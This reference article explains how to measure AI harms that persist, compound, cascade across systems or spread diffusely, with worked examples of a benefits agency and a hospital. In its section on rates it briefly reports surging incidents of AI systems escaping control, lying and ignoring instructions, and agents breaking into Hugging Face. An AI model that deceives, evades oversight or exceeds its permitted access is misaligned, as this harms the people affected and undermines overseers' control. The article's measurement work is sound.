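# Measuring AI harms that persist, interact and spread, beyond counting single errors

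## What error counts record and what they leave out

Companies, researchers and public bodies track the harm done by artificial intelligence (AI) systems mainly by counting separate events. A developer runs a new model through thousands of test questions before release and counts the answers that break a safety rule. Researchers and volunteers collect news reports about AI systems that hurt someone, and count the entries. A government department that plans to use an AI system lists the things that might go wrong. Counting works well when each event is independent of the others and ends quickly, but some harms can last for months, cause other losses, pass from one computer system to another, or spread so thinly over a population that nobody files a report. Public health, humanitarian aid and financial regulation have older methods for such harms, and AI researchers have started to borrow them.

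An **error** is a single wrong output or action of an AI system, whether or not it harms anyone. An **incident** is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, so harmless errors and unrecorded harms are not incidents. **Harm** is a loss to a person, group or institution, compared with what would have happened otherwise. If a faulty model stops a benefit payment in a month when the claim was going to end anyway, the claimant has lost nothing through the error. **Exposure** is the opportunity for a harm to occur, such as a conversation, a decision or a person-year of use (one person using a system for one year). Error counts leave out exposure, so a hundred errors in 200 decisions and a hundred errors in two million are recorded as the same number.

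Usage outside these definitions is looser. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus, as of July 2025, on what an AI "incident" is. It adopted a working definition that includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

### The unit in each practice

Safety evaluations count failed test items. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of how a model behaves, and a benchmark as the standard set of data, tasks and metrics for comparing models. A typical measure is the HONEST score, which *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) includes in its review. It is the proportion of a language model's text completions that contain offensive content, so a score of 0.04 means that four completions in a hundred were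 offensive. The score does not measure how those four affected a reader, and in a laboratory there may be no reader. Safety engineers would call the result a sign of a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm.

Incident databases count events rather than individual errors. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive that opened to the public in November 2020. In their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) distinguish a report, which is a source document, from an incident, which is the editors' summary of one harmful or nearly harmful event. Ten newspaper articles about one crash therefore count as one incident, and a lawsuit two years later is treated as a development of that incident. Errors confined to testing do not qualify. One entry can also include more than one harm, because some entries follow the press in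 combining several related events, as Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs a similar monitor and has the same problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of reducing a long, complicated story to a clear count.

An organisation writes an impact assessment before it puts a system to work, and lists the risks individually. A British case shows how much a single entry can leave out. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used Home Office travel records to look for parents who were claiming Child Benefit after moving abroad. This was data matching rather than AI, but it involved the same kind of assessment. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC did foresee in its equality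 impact assessment that eligible families would lose their payments for a time, but described the effect on them as a small administrative burden.

### One hundred stopped payments

Suppose a benefits agency pays £400 a month to each of 50,000 households and uses an AI model to check their claims. One month the model wrongly marks 100 households as hiding income, and the agency stops their payments. The agency's log shows 100 errors. An incident database would probably hold one entry, if a newspaper reported the errors. The developer's test report, written a year earlier, might mention 20 wrong answers on 10,000 old claims, the same 0.2% error rate. The impact assessment has a line about delays for some claimants.

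All of these figures can be correct, and none gives the length of the loss. Say that the agency puts things right at the following pace:

| Payments resume after | Households | Monthly payments missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 60 |
| 3 months | 30 | 90 |
| 12 months | 10 | 120 |
| **Total** | **100** | **270** |

The households lose a total of £108,000, and the ten worst affected account for 44% of it. If a second agency wrongly stops 100 payments but restores each within three days, its claimants go without about 10 monthly payments in total, or £4,000. Both agencies have the same error count, but the loss at the first is 27 times as large.

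HMRC could not have filled in such a table, because when the National Audit Office asked for the average time it took to reinstate payments, HMRC was unable to give one. Other figures give a rough idea of how many families waited longest. The news site The Detail reported in *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* that around 13,700 of some 23,800 families had lost their payments wrongly. By the end of December 2025, two months after it had stopped opening new enquiries, HMRC had completed about 93% of the enquiries into claims that it confirmed as eligible. The other 7% is roughly 960 families still waiting for a decision, though some may have had their money back by then.

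A loss of income also leads to other losses. In the invented agency, 20 of the 100 households miss a rent payment, and four of those lose their homes. A refund gives those four back the £400 a month but not their tenancies. This pattern, in which one loss makes another more likely or worse, is called compounding harm. The error log leaves out the evictions because landlords who have never heard of the model carry them out months later. The log also doesn't record whether a household has savings, although that may decide which households end up in court.

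The agency's database now lists 100 households as hiding income. Each night the agency sends a copy to the housing office, which uses it to decide on rent support and refuses 40 of the households. The housing office's ordinary software applies its rules correctly to the data it receives, so staff there see no fault, and neither office logs a new AI error. If the agency corrects its own file but not the copy, the refusals continue after the agency has closed the case. A cascade is a sequence like this, in which the effect of one system causes effects in the next.

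HMRC's matches came from airline data, which record an intention to travel and may not reflect an actual departure. Some people flew out of Northern Ireland but came home through Dublin and crossed the land border by road, so the flight data had no record of their return. In the pilot, staff first looked for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK, and this check removed 12% of the matches. HMRC dropped it as the first step in the full rollout because it judged the check too complicated for its temporary staff.

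The last omission, and the hardest to see, is **diffuse harm**, which is too small or scattered to appear as an incident and shows only across a population. Before the errors, 1,000 eligible households applied to the invented agency each month. After people heard about the errors, only 970 applied each month for the next six months. That left 180 households without support they had a right to, more than the number whose payments the agency stopped, and none of them had a decision to appeal. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) compares diffuse harm to air pollution, where each release of waste may do little and people with asthma cannot link their illness to a particular chimney.

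Population figures can be hard to interpret because they change for many reasons. Thomas and Bartolo report that when US unemployment offices adopted ID.me, a service that checks identity by facial recognition, the number of people receiving benefits fell by 40% in three weeks. Some of those who dropped out were presumably fraudsters, but others were people like Bill Baine, who went without benefits for months because the software did not recognise his face. It is unclear how many there were of each. Similarly, a recovering job market might account for some of the missing 30 applicants a month.

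### The same gap in published measures

The widest survey of measures is by Rismani and colleagues. They searched two large computing libraries for papers from January 2017 to August 2023 that proposed a way to measure whether an AI system meets one of eleven ethical principles, such as fairness or privacy. They added papers from reference lists and from three experts. After removing duplicates, they screened 1,618 titles and abstracts, read 593 papers in full and kept 257. These papers yielded 791 separate measures, and the team noted which part of the system each one examines.

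The team found that 453 measures (57.3%) assess the model, 337 (42.6%) assess its output, and 201 (25.4%) assess what passes between the output and its user, such as how often people accept a suggestion. The shares add up to more than 100% because a measure can count under more than one heading. Only a small subset of the measures look at how one part of a system affects another, and most of those that cover a whole system concern energy use and emissions. None of the papers traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced, and only a few, which tracked energy or carbon, discussed how their measures could support long-term monitoring.

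This evidence is limited at the end of 2026. The searches stopped more than three years ago, before most of today's AI agents existed, and they covered computing venues, where an epidemiologist's study of a benefits system would probably not appear. Between July and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues gathered 186 reports that developers had published with their models, along with 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They found that developers' reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial, and that their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. But the review covers only what its taxonomy calls base-level evaluation, meaning properties of a model that evaluators can test without knowing where it will be used. It leaves out effects on trust, inequality or work because these depend on the deployment. That is a reasonable limit for a study of general-purpose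 models, but the review therefore cannot show how much those effects are being measured.

Severity scales add some of what error counts leave out, since they separate a nuisance from a disaster. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* rates every entry in the AI Incident Database on 13 categories of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A language model assigns the ratings, and the tracker's makers report that it agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. According to the page, scoring incidents one at a time misses diffuse harms that accumulate over many events, such as the displacement of workers.

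Rating each category of harm separately can also underrate harm that is spread across several. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of rules for deciding which incidents deserve an international response by applying them to ten cases. Two of the cases, the mass production of sexual deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, scored level 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4, the threshold for a severe harm, in any of them. The scale had no way to combine scores across categories. The rules caught both cases only because they included a step that groups small events with a common cause and judges them together.

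Coding rules can leave out part of a chain of effects even when the source material describes all of it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors about their risks. Its codebook sorts incidents into three layers by whether the harm arose in the system's own output, in people's use of it, or in wider systems such as labour markets and institutions. Coders had to record "the first layer at which harm occurred, one per incident". They placed 1,107 incidents in the first layer, 472 in the second and 315 in the third.

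These totals cannot show that only a sixth of AI incidents affect society at large, because the codebook assigns a wrong output that harms the person it concerns to the first layer. The 100 stopped payments would stay in that layer whatever happened afterwards to rents, housing support or applications. Only a harm that exists solely in aggregate counts as systemic from the start. The rule matters little for the study itself, which matches incidents to company filings by type of risk rather than by layer and let coders enter several kinds of harm for one incident. It becomes a problem when someone uses the totals for another purpose. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, also records a single failure for each incident, the one closest to the harm. It acknowledges that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce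 a reportable event.

### What the counts are for

The people who built AI incident databases mostly knew that their counts leave harms out. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called their own database's definition of an incident "eventy" and created a second category, the issue, for harms that have yet to occur or be detected. The database now also classes aggregate studies that identify no particular event as issues. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against treating the archive as a complete census of AI harm, or its counts as safety rates, because press coverage alone would skew them. They describe the archive as strongest when used as a map of documented events.

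AI incident records were modelled on those in aviation. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, which it credits to decades of repeated safety improvements. To learn from failures in this way, an investigator needs a definite event with a date, a system and a cause. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists other uses for such records, including spotting new risks, checking whether a safeguard works and pricing insurance. Failed test items have different advantages, because they are recorded before anyone outside the laboratory has encountered the system and another team can rerun them.

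The hypothetical agency also needs its count of 100 wrongly stopped payments. Staff use it to work out how many letters to write and how many payments to restore. If last year's version of the model wrongly stopped only 30 payments in the same 50,000 decisions, the agency has good reason to switch back to it immediately, long before anyone knows what happened to the four households that lost their homes.

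## Setting the boundary and tracing the chain of effects

Before measuring any harm, an assessor has to choose a unit to study, the people to include, a period, and a point at which to stop following the effects. The invented benefits agency could count only the 100 payments that its model wrongly halted, or it could also include the 40 refusals of rent support, the four lost homes and the 180 households that never applied. All of these boundaries are defensible, but they give very different totals.

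### The unit, the people and the period

Most assessors use a single AI system as the unit of assessment. The agency knows which version of its model ran, holds the records and can switch the model off if the result is bad. Assessing a single system also makes it easier to compare two versions or products. But this approach misses harm once it spreads beyond the system, as happened when the housing office received the copied records.

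An assessor can also follow one person. Someone who spends a year with a claimant sees the stopped payment, the refused rent support and the eviction notice in the order they arrived, whichever office caused them. The assessor may also learn what broke the chain for somebody else, such as savings or a relative with a spare room. This is a good way to find links nobody suspected. But it is slow, it needs people's consent to combine records from several offices, and an assessor cannot tell from 20 life histories how common each outcome is.

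The unit can also be a community, such as the tenants of one district. This suits diffuse harms and harms with several sources. A survey of the district is more likely to find the 180 missing applicants than a search of the agency's records. But it is harder to tell the model's effects from those of other causes, such as a rise in rents in the same year. Separating them requires a comparison with a world without the AI system, which a later section covers. An assessor can combine the units by interviewing a few people to find the links and then surveying the community to count them.

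Which people to include depends on the decision the assessment is for. The agency's files name only the claimant, although partners and children lose the same income. If the agency is working out compensation, it may be enough to include claimants and their households. If it is deciding whether to keep the model, it also needs to include people who changed their behaviour because of the model, even those who never applied. A wider group includes more of the harm but is harder to check, because the agency has no list of its members.

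The assessment period can change the result as much as the unit does. The 100 households missed 270 monthly payments in total, but an assessment that ends after one month would count only 100 of them, and one that ends after three months would count 180. At three months, the ten worst-affected households look the same as the 30 that are about to get their money back.

A short period also has advantages, because the result arrives in time to act on and fewer other events affect it. The legal scholar Christofi (2023), in *Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights*, draws on environmental assessment to describe the trade-off. Conclusions become less certain as the period gets longer, and it becomes harder to single out one effect as significant as the area gets larger. Christofi suggests moderation, which is sensible but doesn't set a specific length. It may help to base the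 period on the slowest loss being studied. If evictions in the district usually take nine months, an assessment that ends after six will find almost none.

### Cascades inside an AI system

Even the boundary of a single AI system can be unclear, because several companies may supply its parts. For a customer-service chatbot, one company may have trained the model, another may host it, and a third may have added safety filters and its own documents. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call these parts components. They describe a cascade as the process in which components alter what other components receive and do, through a series of inputs and outputs. An effect can grow, weaken or cancel out along the way, so a cascade in their sense need not be harmful.

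They look at cascades from two viewpoints. In a component cascade, the question is what each part does to the data or to the model. Neumann and Singh distinguish five kinds of transformation:

| Transformation | What the component does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentative | Adds information or abilities | Document search, access to tools |
| Behavioural | Changes how the model processes information | Standing instructions from the developer, further training |
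| End-user contextual | Brings in information about the individual user | Conversation history, saved preferences |
| Restrictive | Removes or suppresses inputs or outputs | Safety filters, refusals |
| Presentational | Changes the format or layout | Response templates |

The list leaves out some things, such as access controls and limits on use. The transformations accumulate as the model developer sets basic limits, a business customer adds instructions and the user adds preferences. They can reinforce one another or conflict.

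A stakeholder cascade is the same chain described by who controls each part. Each person or organisation usually sees only the part it manages. A system may combine a user's request with stored preferences, then apply the developer's instructions and the platform's rules, and afterwards it is hard to tell which of these shaped the answer. This matters to anyone seeking redress, because the organisation that should repair the fault may not know it contributed.

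Neumann and Singh illustrate the idea with a company's mental health chatbot for staff. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a company database supplies the employee's recent messages, which mention project deadlines and working late at night. An outside service analyses the material and flags signs of a mental health crisis. The company's server receives a crisis plan and passes it, with the context, to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply to a crisis. The remark about momentary stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report on file.

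It is hard to say which component made the error. The database retrieved the right messages, and the language model responded to the crisis that the detector reported. The crisis detector is the obvious candidate, but it might do well when tested on isolated messages and fail only when the input also includes a week of late nights. Each component could therefore pass its own tests.

Checking these supply chains one component at a time is not enough, partly because components call each other repeatedly, form loops and switch on only under certain conditions, so an effect may exist only in the combination. Neumann and Singh call this non-modularity, and borrow a comparison with food in which an inspector can lift an ingredient out of a salad but not out of a blended soup. The supply chains are also opaque. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) lets outsiders examine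 the model, but the software that a customer builds around it can remain closed.

The last, which they call dynamism, is that the configuration keeps changing. The crisis detector sends positive and negative results down different paths, so two employees may in effect use two different systems. AI agents add to this because they can choose their tools while they work. After an auditor approves one configuration, the system may run in another that the auditor has never seen.

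Testing the whole application avoids some of these problems because the tester sees the final output. But a tester who finds an unnecessary crisis report still doesn't know where it came from, and testers will miss such reports altogether if the test never includes a tired employee with a deadline. Neumann and Singh want audits of cascades to complement existing tests rather than replace them.

Neumann and Singh argue from examples, and the chatbot is hypothetical. They give no measured effect sizes, such as how often cascades turn harmless inputs into harmful outcomes or how many harms component tests miss. They do cite research in which performance fell along chains of small AI models. Their case for looking for these effects is persuasive, but an evaluator cannot use it to predict what a particular audit will find. They also leave the methods for tracing effects between components largely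 to future research. A later section covers numerical models of how failures spread, which fill some of these gaps.

The chatbot example ends when someone files the report, which is roughly where the harm would begin. The employee might, for example, lose a promotion because of the report. Whoever measures the harm has to follow its effects beyond the software.

### Working backwards from losses

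An assessor can also start from the loss and work backwards. Safety engineers do this with System Theoretic Process Analysis, which they have used mainly on hazardous technology such as nuclear power plants. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts the method to AI as Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

The analysis begins by defining losses, hazards and the system boundary. A loss occurs when people with a stake in the system lose something they value. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. The system boundary encloses the parts that somebody in the analysis can control. In one example, a company is repairing a roof. The loss is a worker's life, the hazard is a steep, bare edge, and the boundary is drawn around that roof because the company cannot put up fences on the house next door.

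They advise analysts to choose the boundary by asking what the system's designers control, how much the analysts know about each part, and what goal regulations or policies set for the analysis. Their published example is COMPAS, software from the company Northpointe that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The example lists four losses: Northpointe's reputation, justice, the judge's credibility and privacy. It then draws three boundaries and connects the hazards in each to the losses:

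| System boundary | Hazard | Linked losses |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's use of COMPAS in a trial | The judge misunderstands the prediction | Justice, judge's credibility |
| | The judge misuses the prediction | Justice, judge's credibility |
| | The judge misuses the system | None listed |
| Preparation of the data | The data are not properly anonymised | Northpointe's reputation, privacy |
| | The data are of low quality | Northpointe's reputation, justice |
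| | The data leave out some racial groups | Justice, judge's credibility |
| Development of the model | The model predicts reoffending inaccurately | Northpointe's reputation, justice, judge's credibility |
| | The developers do not understand how it makes predictions | Northpointe's reputation, justice |

Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part and what information comes back. For every action, the analyst asks how it could create a hazard if it is missing, wrong, too early, too late, stopped too soon or continued too long. In the COMPAS example, the judge might enter incorrect information. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons. The judge may not know what data the software needs, and the software returns a score without any feedback on the quality of the entries. The analyst can now trace the chain from the missing check to the wrong entry to the misuse of the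 system.

The chain should then lead to a loss, as the method requires, but the published example lists none for that hazard. "Justice" is the obvious candidate. Even with that link, the analysis would leave out effects beyond the court. A defendant who spends extra months in jail may lose a job and a home, and neither is among the four losses.

A boundary drawn around what people can control leaves out what employers and landlords do, because Northpointe has no say over them. This rule helps find somebody who can remove a hazard, but it is a poor way to measure harm, which can spread beyond what that person controls. An assessor can keep two boundaries, a narrow one for deciding who must act and a wider one for adding up what people lost.

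Within the narrow boundary, PHASE can find problems that component tests miss. One case study concerns an alarm under development in the Netherlands that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. The model could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a misdiagnosis if a doctor trusts it too much or misreads it. The diagram also shows who is in control. If the hospital requires doctors to follow the alarm, the alarm controls the doctor, even if it is described as decision support.

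Rismani and colleagues keep the work manageable by suggesting usually four to six losses and never more than ten, two to six hazards to begin with, and two to five explanations for each unsafe action. An analyst can use these limits to judge when a list is long enough to work with, but not whether a loss left off the list mattered more than those on it. The result also depends on the analyst's values and assumptions, so Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts do the work and compare their lists. They have tried the method on three systems and with students, which is too little testing to know how often different teams would agree.

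### Starting from a community

PHASE starts with a system and identifies whom it could harm, whereas cumulative impact assessment starts with a community and identifies what is already harming it. The approach comes from environmental protection, where regulators have long judged each factory separately. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has acknowledged that, as a result, companies often find it easier to open a polluting site in a place that already has seven than in a place that has none.

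EPA's *Interim Framework for Advancing Consideration of Cumulative Impacts* (2024) defines cumulative impacts as people's total exposure to combinations of stressors, together with the effects on their health and quality of life. A stressor is anything that puts pressure on people, whether chemical, like lead, or non-chemical, like poverty or a lack of health care. Exposure has a broader meaning here than in the rest of this reference because it includes what has built up over a person's lifetime.

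The assessment has four phases. Officials first decide whether it is feasible and what decision it should inform. They then set the area, the period and the stressors to study. In the third phase, they describe present conditions and estimate how each option would change them. Finally, they use the results to choose between the options, and they record their reasons.

EPA's work in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, shows how residents can help to set the boundary. Local leaders were worried about lead after an explosion at a smelter, and EPA began by advising schools and childcare centres within five miles. It then gathered data on conditions in the county and checked them with community organisations. The final assessment covered lead, air quality and asthma, as well as the health and deaths of Black mothers, which EPA would have had no reason to examine if it had assessed only the smelter.

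EPA allows an assessment to concentrate on the exposures and effects that matter most to the decision. It does not ask assessors to add up every stressor in a person's life, which would be impossible. This advice is also useful for AI assessors, although it does not specify who judges what matters.

The framework's status is uncertain. EPA issued it as a non-binding draft for its own staff. Comments were due by 19 February 2025, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Released Interim Framework for Advancing Consideration of Cumulative Impacts*. Five days earlier, a group of trade associations sent EPA a *Request for Withdrawal of EPA's Interim Framework* (2025). The agency's *Cumulative Impacts* page still linked to the draft in August 2026, and EPA seems not to have issued a final version. That month, Bogardus (2026), in *EPA to trim environmental justice rules*,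 reported that EPA planned to rescind parts of its rules against discrimination, so the agency is unlikely to develop the idea soon, though the method can be used without its support.

Christofi has proposed a version for "smart cities", where public bodies and companies install sensors and algorithms one project at a time. An earlier study counted 321 such initiatives in Amsterdam, with no central plan behind them. In Christofi's version, the pressure falls on a right rather than on a river or a neighbourhood's health.

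In a privacy example, a city puts cameras at busy junctions to count passers-by, then sensors in parks to see how people exercise, then more on buses to measure crowding. It then fits street lights with noise meters that dim the lamps when people are loud at night. Each project has a decent purpose and its own safeguards, and a lawyer might find each one proportionate. Together, the projects could let someone reconstruct a resident's day, and residents might begin to avoid the park or behave differently there.

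To assess this, a city would first choose which rights to examine and how to measure their condition, as an environmental assessor chooses to study water quality and then tests for a contaminant. It would next list all the projects that could affect those rights and keep those whose combined effect might be significant. It would then establish the current condition of the rights and what led to it, before estimating what another project would add. The same steps would suit a district where the benefits office, the housing office and the job centre each use their own model, because the same families might lose out in all three even if each office could justify its model.

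The proposal is a legal argument and does not test the method. Christofi points out that nobody knows whether residents who feel watched stay away from public places. Often there is not even a list of the projects. Amsterdam now requires organisations to report sensors that collect data in public spaces, but EU law does not oblige them to publish their data protection assessments. Those assessments would be the best source on how each project affects people.

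### How assessors lose sight of harm

The simplest mistake is to stop tracing effects at the first harm, as *Whose Risks Count?* had to when it assigned each incident to a layer. An assessor may do this because the first harm has the clearest link to the system.

A subtler problem arises when assessors rely on the same data as the tool they are assessing. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials use an algorithm to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) explains that the algorithm predicts repeat reports and foster care placements instead of abuse itself, because reports and placements leave records. The paper credits the writer Virginia Eubanks with the objection that abuse never reported to an agency stays invisible, while families who already have frequent contact with public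 agencies look more dangerous. An assessor who measured the tool's effects with the same records would repeat the mistake and find that the tool works well.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude more broadly that an "impact" is a stand-in for harm, which the parties to an assessment construct rather than discover, so that an organisation can measure it and act on it. An environmental assessment, for example, estimates how much pollution a project would add to a river, but not the illness or ruined crops that follow. HMRC's "small administrative burden" was an impact of this sort, standing in for the months the families spent without money.

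Impacts can be accurate even though they are constructed, and organisations could hardly compare projects without them. But an impact is a stand-in for a harm and may stop matching it, especially when the affected people have no part in choosing it. In 2018 Facebook commissioned an assessment of its effects on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused the platform of a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The assessors listed effects on rights such as security and privacy, and noted that accounts spreading hatred might escape removal. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the assessors never mentioned the refugee crisis. Nothing obliged them to consult the people who had fled. The assessment and public pressure did lead Facebook to remove accounts linked to the Myanmar military.

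The opposite mistake is to keep tracing effects without a stopping point. Each lost home leads to a change of school, a longer journey to work, perhaps a divorce. As the list grows, the evidence for each new effect gets weaker, until readers can no longer tell the documented effects from the guesses. Metcalf and colleagues describe a related problem, the "assessor's regress". Assessors need a complete list of harms to know whether an assessment has found them all, but they have to do an assessment to get that list.

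They argue that only an accepted body with the power to demand changes can end the regress. It would bring together technical experts, regulators and affected communities until they agree that the list is adequate. Their agreement gives the decision to stop some legitimacy, but a committee can agree for bad reasons, such as fatigue, so outsiders need some way to check its work.

### A stopping rule that others can check

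The ideas above can be combined into a rule that the assessor writes down before tracing begins. Treat each line of effects as a branch. Follow it one effect at a time, and stop only when at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The next effect falls outside the agreed group of people or after the agreed end date.
2. The assessor has searched every source named in the plan and found nothing that connects the next effect to the last one.
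3. On the highest plausible estimate, the next effect and anything likely to follow from it would add less than an agreed share of the loss already counted, and nobody could lose their life, health, home or liberty through it.

Tracing should continue after it reaches a harm, so someone who has counted the four lost homes must still ask what happened to the people who lived in them. The third condition applies EPA's advice to focus on what matters to the decision, and uses a number that others can dispute.

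Suppose the benefits agency covers the households in its area for 24 months and sets the share at 5%. The stopped payments came to £108,000, so a branch worth less than £5,400 can end. Four of its branches might look like this:

| Branch | Last effect counted | Next effect considered | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed rent | Four households lose their homes and three children change school | Lower exam results | After the end date |
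| Copied record | The housing office refuses 40 households | Loans from relatives | No evidence in files or interviews |
| Fewer applications | 180 eligible households go without support | More visits to food banks | Food banks do not record the reason for a visit |
| Bank charges | 100 households miss at least one payment | Fees of at most £25 per household | At most £2,500, or 2.3% of the loss counted |

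The report lists the exam results, the loans and the food bank visits as unknown rather than zero. If the food banks start asking visitors why they came, the agency can reopen that branch of the analysis.

To test the stopping rule, two assessors can separately trace the same branches from the same records, then compare where they stopped and why. If they agree on 18 of 20 branches, the other two show where the plan was vague. If they agree on only ten, the boundary depends on who did the work, and so will any total the agency publishes. Claimants should then see the list of closed branches and be able to reopen one, because the two assessors could agree because both overlooked the same effect. Claimants may also know of branches that nobody at the agency thought to start, which no stopping rule can reveal.

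## Turning counts into rates

A boundary settles which events to count, but the total still needs something to be compared with. In July 2026 people reported more than 300 cases of AI systems escaping control, lying, ignoring instructions or acting harmfully, nearly twice as many as in June, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The rise may well mean that the systems became more dangerous. But a count of this kind mixes three quantities:

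recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

An invented chatbot shows how far the count can drift from the danger:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 3 million |
| Harmful conversations per 10,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Total harmful conversations | 400 | 600 |
| Share recorded | 5% | 10% |
| **Recorded incidents** | **20** | **60** |

Recorded incidents triple in a year, although each conversation becomes half as likely to do harm. Total harm still grows by half, which matters to anyone who has to treat or compensate the people affected.

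The share of incidents that gets recorded can change very quickly. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relayed an Axios report that raised the known number of incidents involving AI agents from "dozens" to "tens of thousands" within days. The number rose because the public learned of more events, not because the agents had become that much more dangerous, and most of those events are not known to have hurt anyone.

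### Which harms get recorded

A harm has to pass six filters before it appears in a public database, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person willing to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition.

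Losses compound across the six filters. If half of the harms of one type pass each filter, fewer than 2% reach the database. If 90% of another type pass each filter, 53% reach it. The second type would look 34 times as common as the first even if both happened equally often. A shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media in the United States passes the filters easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear in the database.

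The records are also second-hand. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases, which rely on media coverage, over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. None of the 1,331 cases in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes a child's own account, because they all came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform.

Companies could fill many of these gaps, but they have good reasons not to. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that opposing lawyers could use a company's detailed internal account of what went wrong against it. McGregor adds that governments find it politically easier to collect data on security flaws than to collect data that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits.

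Reporting laws don't yet capture every incident. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California officials said the event did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

Reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October, according to AI Incident Database figures reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that greater media scrutiny of AI explains part of the rise.

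Even the method of compiling news stories affects the total. By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218. Human editors decide what enters the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles and works in four-day windows, so a follow-up article a month later can count as a second incident.

A steady bias distorts a total more than a trend. If a database records 3% of harms every year, its trend is right even though its total is far too low. But the share recorded changes over time, which distorts the trend too, and it probably changes most when a subject becomes fashionable.

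### Choosing a denominator

A rate is the number of harms divided by the number of opportunities for harm, the denominator. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that AI governance mostly lacks this denominator. Self-driving cars are the exception, because companies report both crashes and miles driven. In hiring, an estimated 99% of the 500 largest US companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes.

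Healthcare is harder still because it offers several plausible denominators. Santoro discusses three:

- **The model output.** This includes every prediction, risk score or warning, whether or not a clinician sees it. One hospital stay can produce hundreds, and current records cannot show which of them contributed to an outcome.
- **The AI-assisted decision.** This is a documented case in which the system recommends something and a clinician responds. Most electronic health records do not mark such decisions, though better logging could fix that.
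- **The patient encounter.** This is any visit or stay in which an AI system is active. It is the easiest to estimate from existing data, but an encounter in which AI filled in a form counts the same as one in which it drove the diagnosis.

Suppose a hospital has 20 adverse outcomes in a year with 10,000 encounters, 40,000 AI-assisted decisions and 2 million model outputs. Its rate is 2 per 1,000 encounters, 0.5 per 1,000 decisions or 0.01 per 1,000 outputs. A supplier would presumably prefer to advertise the last figure. It could halve that figure by having the software update every risk score twice as often, without benefiting any patient.

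The decision seems the best denominator of the three for most purposes, since it is the point at which AI can change somebody's care. *AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes logging each AI recommendation and whether the expert overrode it. This log would supply the missing denominator, although the proposal promotes the author's own commercial protocol, and an override is a disagreement rather than a harm. The log would not show whether the AI caused the bad outcomes, which a later section discusses.

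Santoro also wants hospitals to break down the denominator by race, gender and insurance status. In the invented hospital, 10 of the 20 adverse outcomes might involve uninsured patients, who account for only 4,000 of the 40,000 decisions. Their rate would be 2.5 per 1,000, compared with 0.28 for everyone else, a difference that the overall rate of 0.5 doesn't show.

AI as a whole has no natural unit of use like the mile. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, tries to build a substitute from public data. It averages several signs of trouble into an incident index and several signs of use into a usage index, with both set to 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio of the incident index to the usage index had fallen by about 80%.

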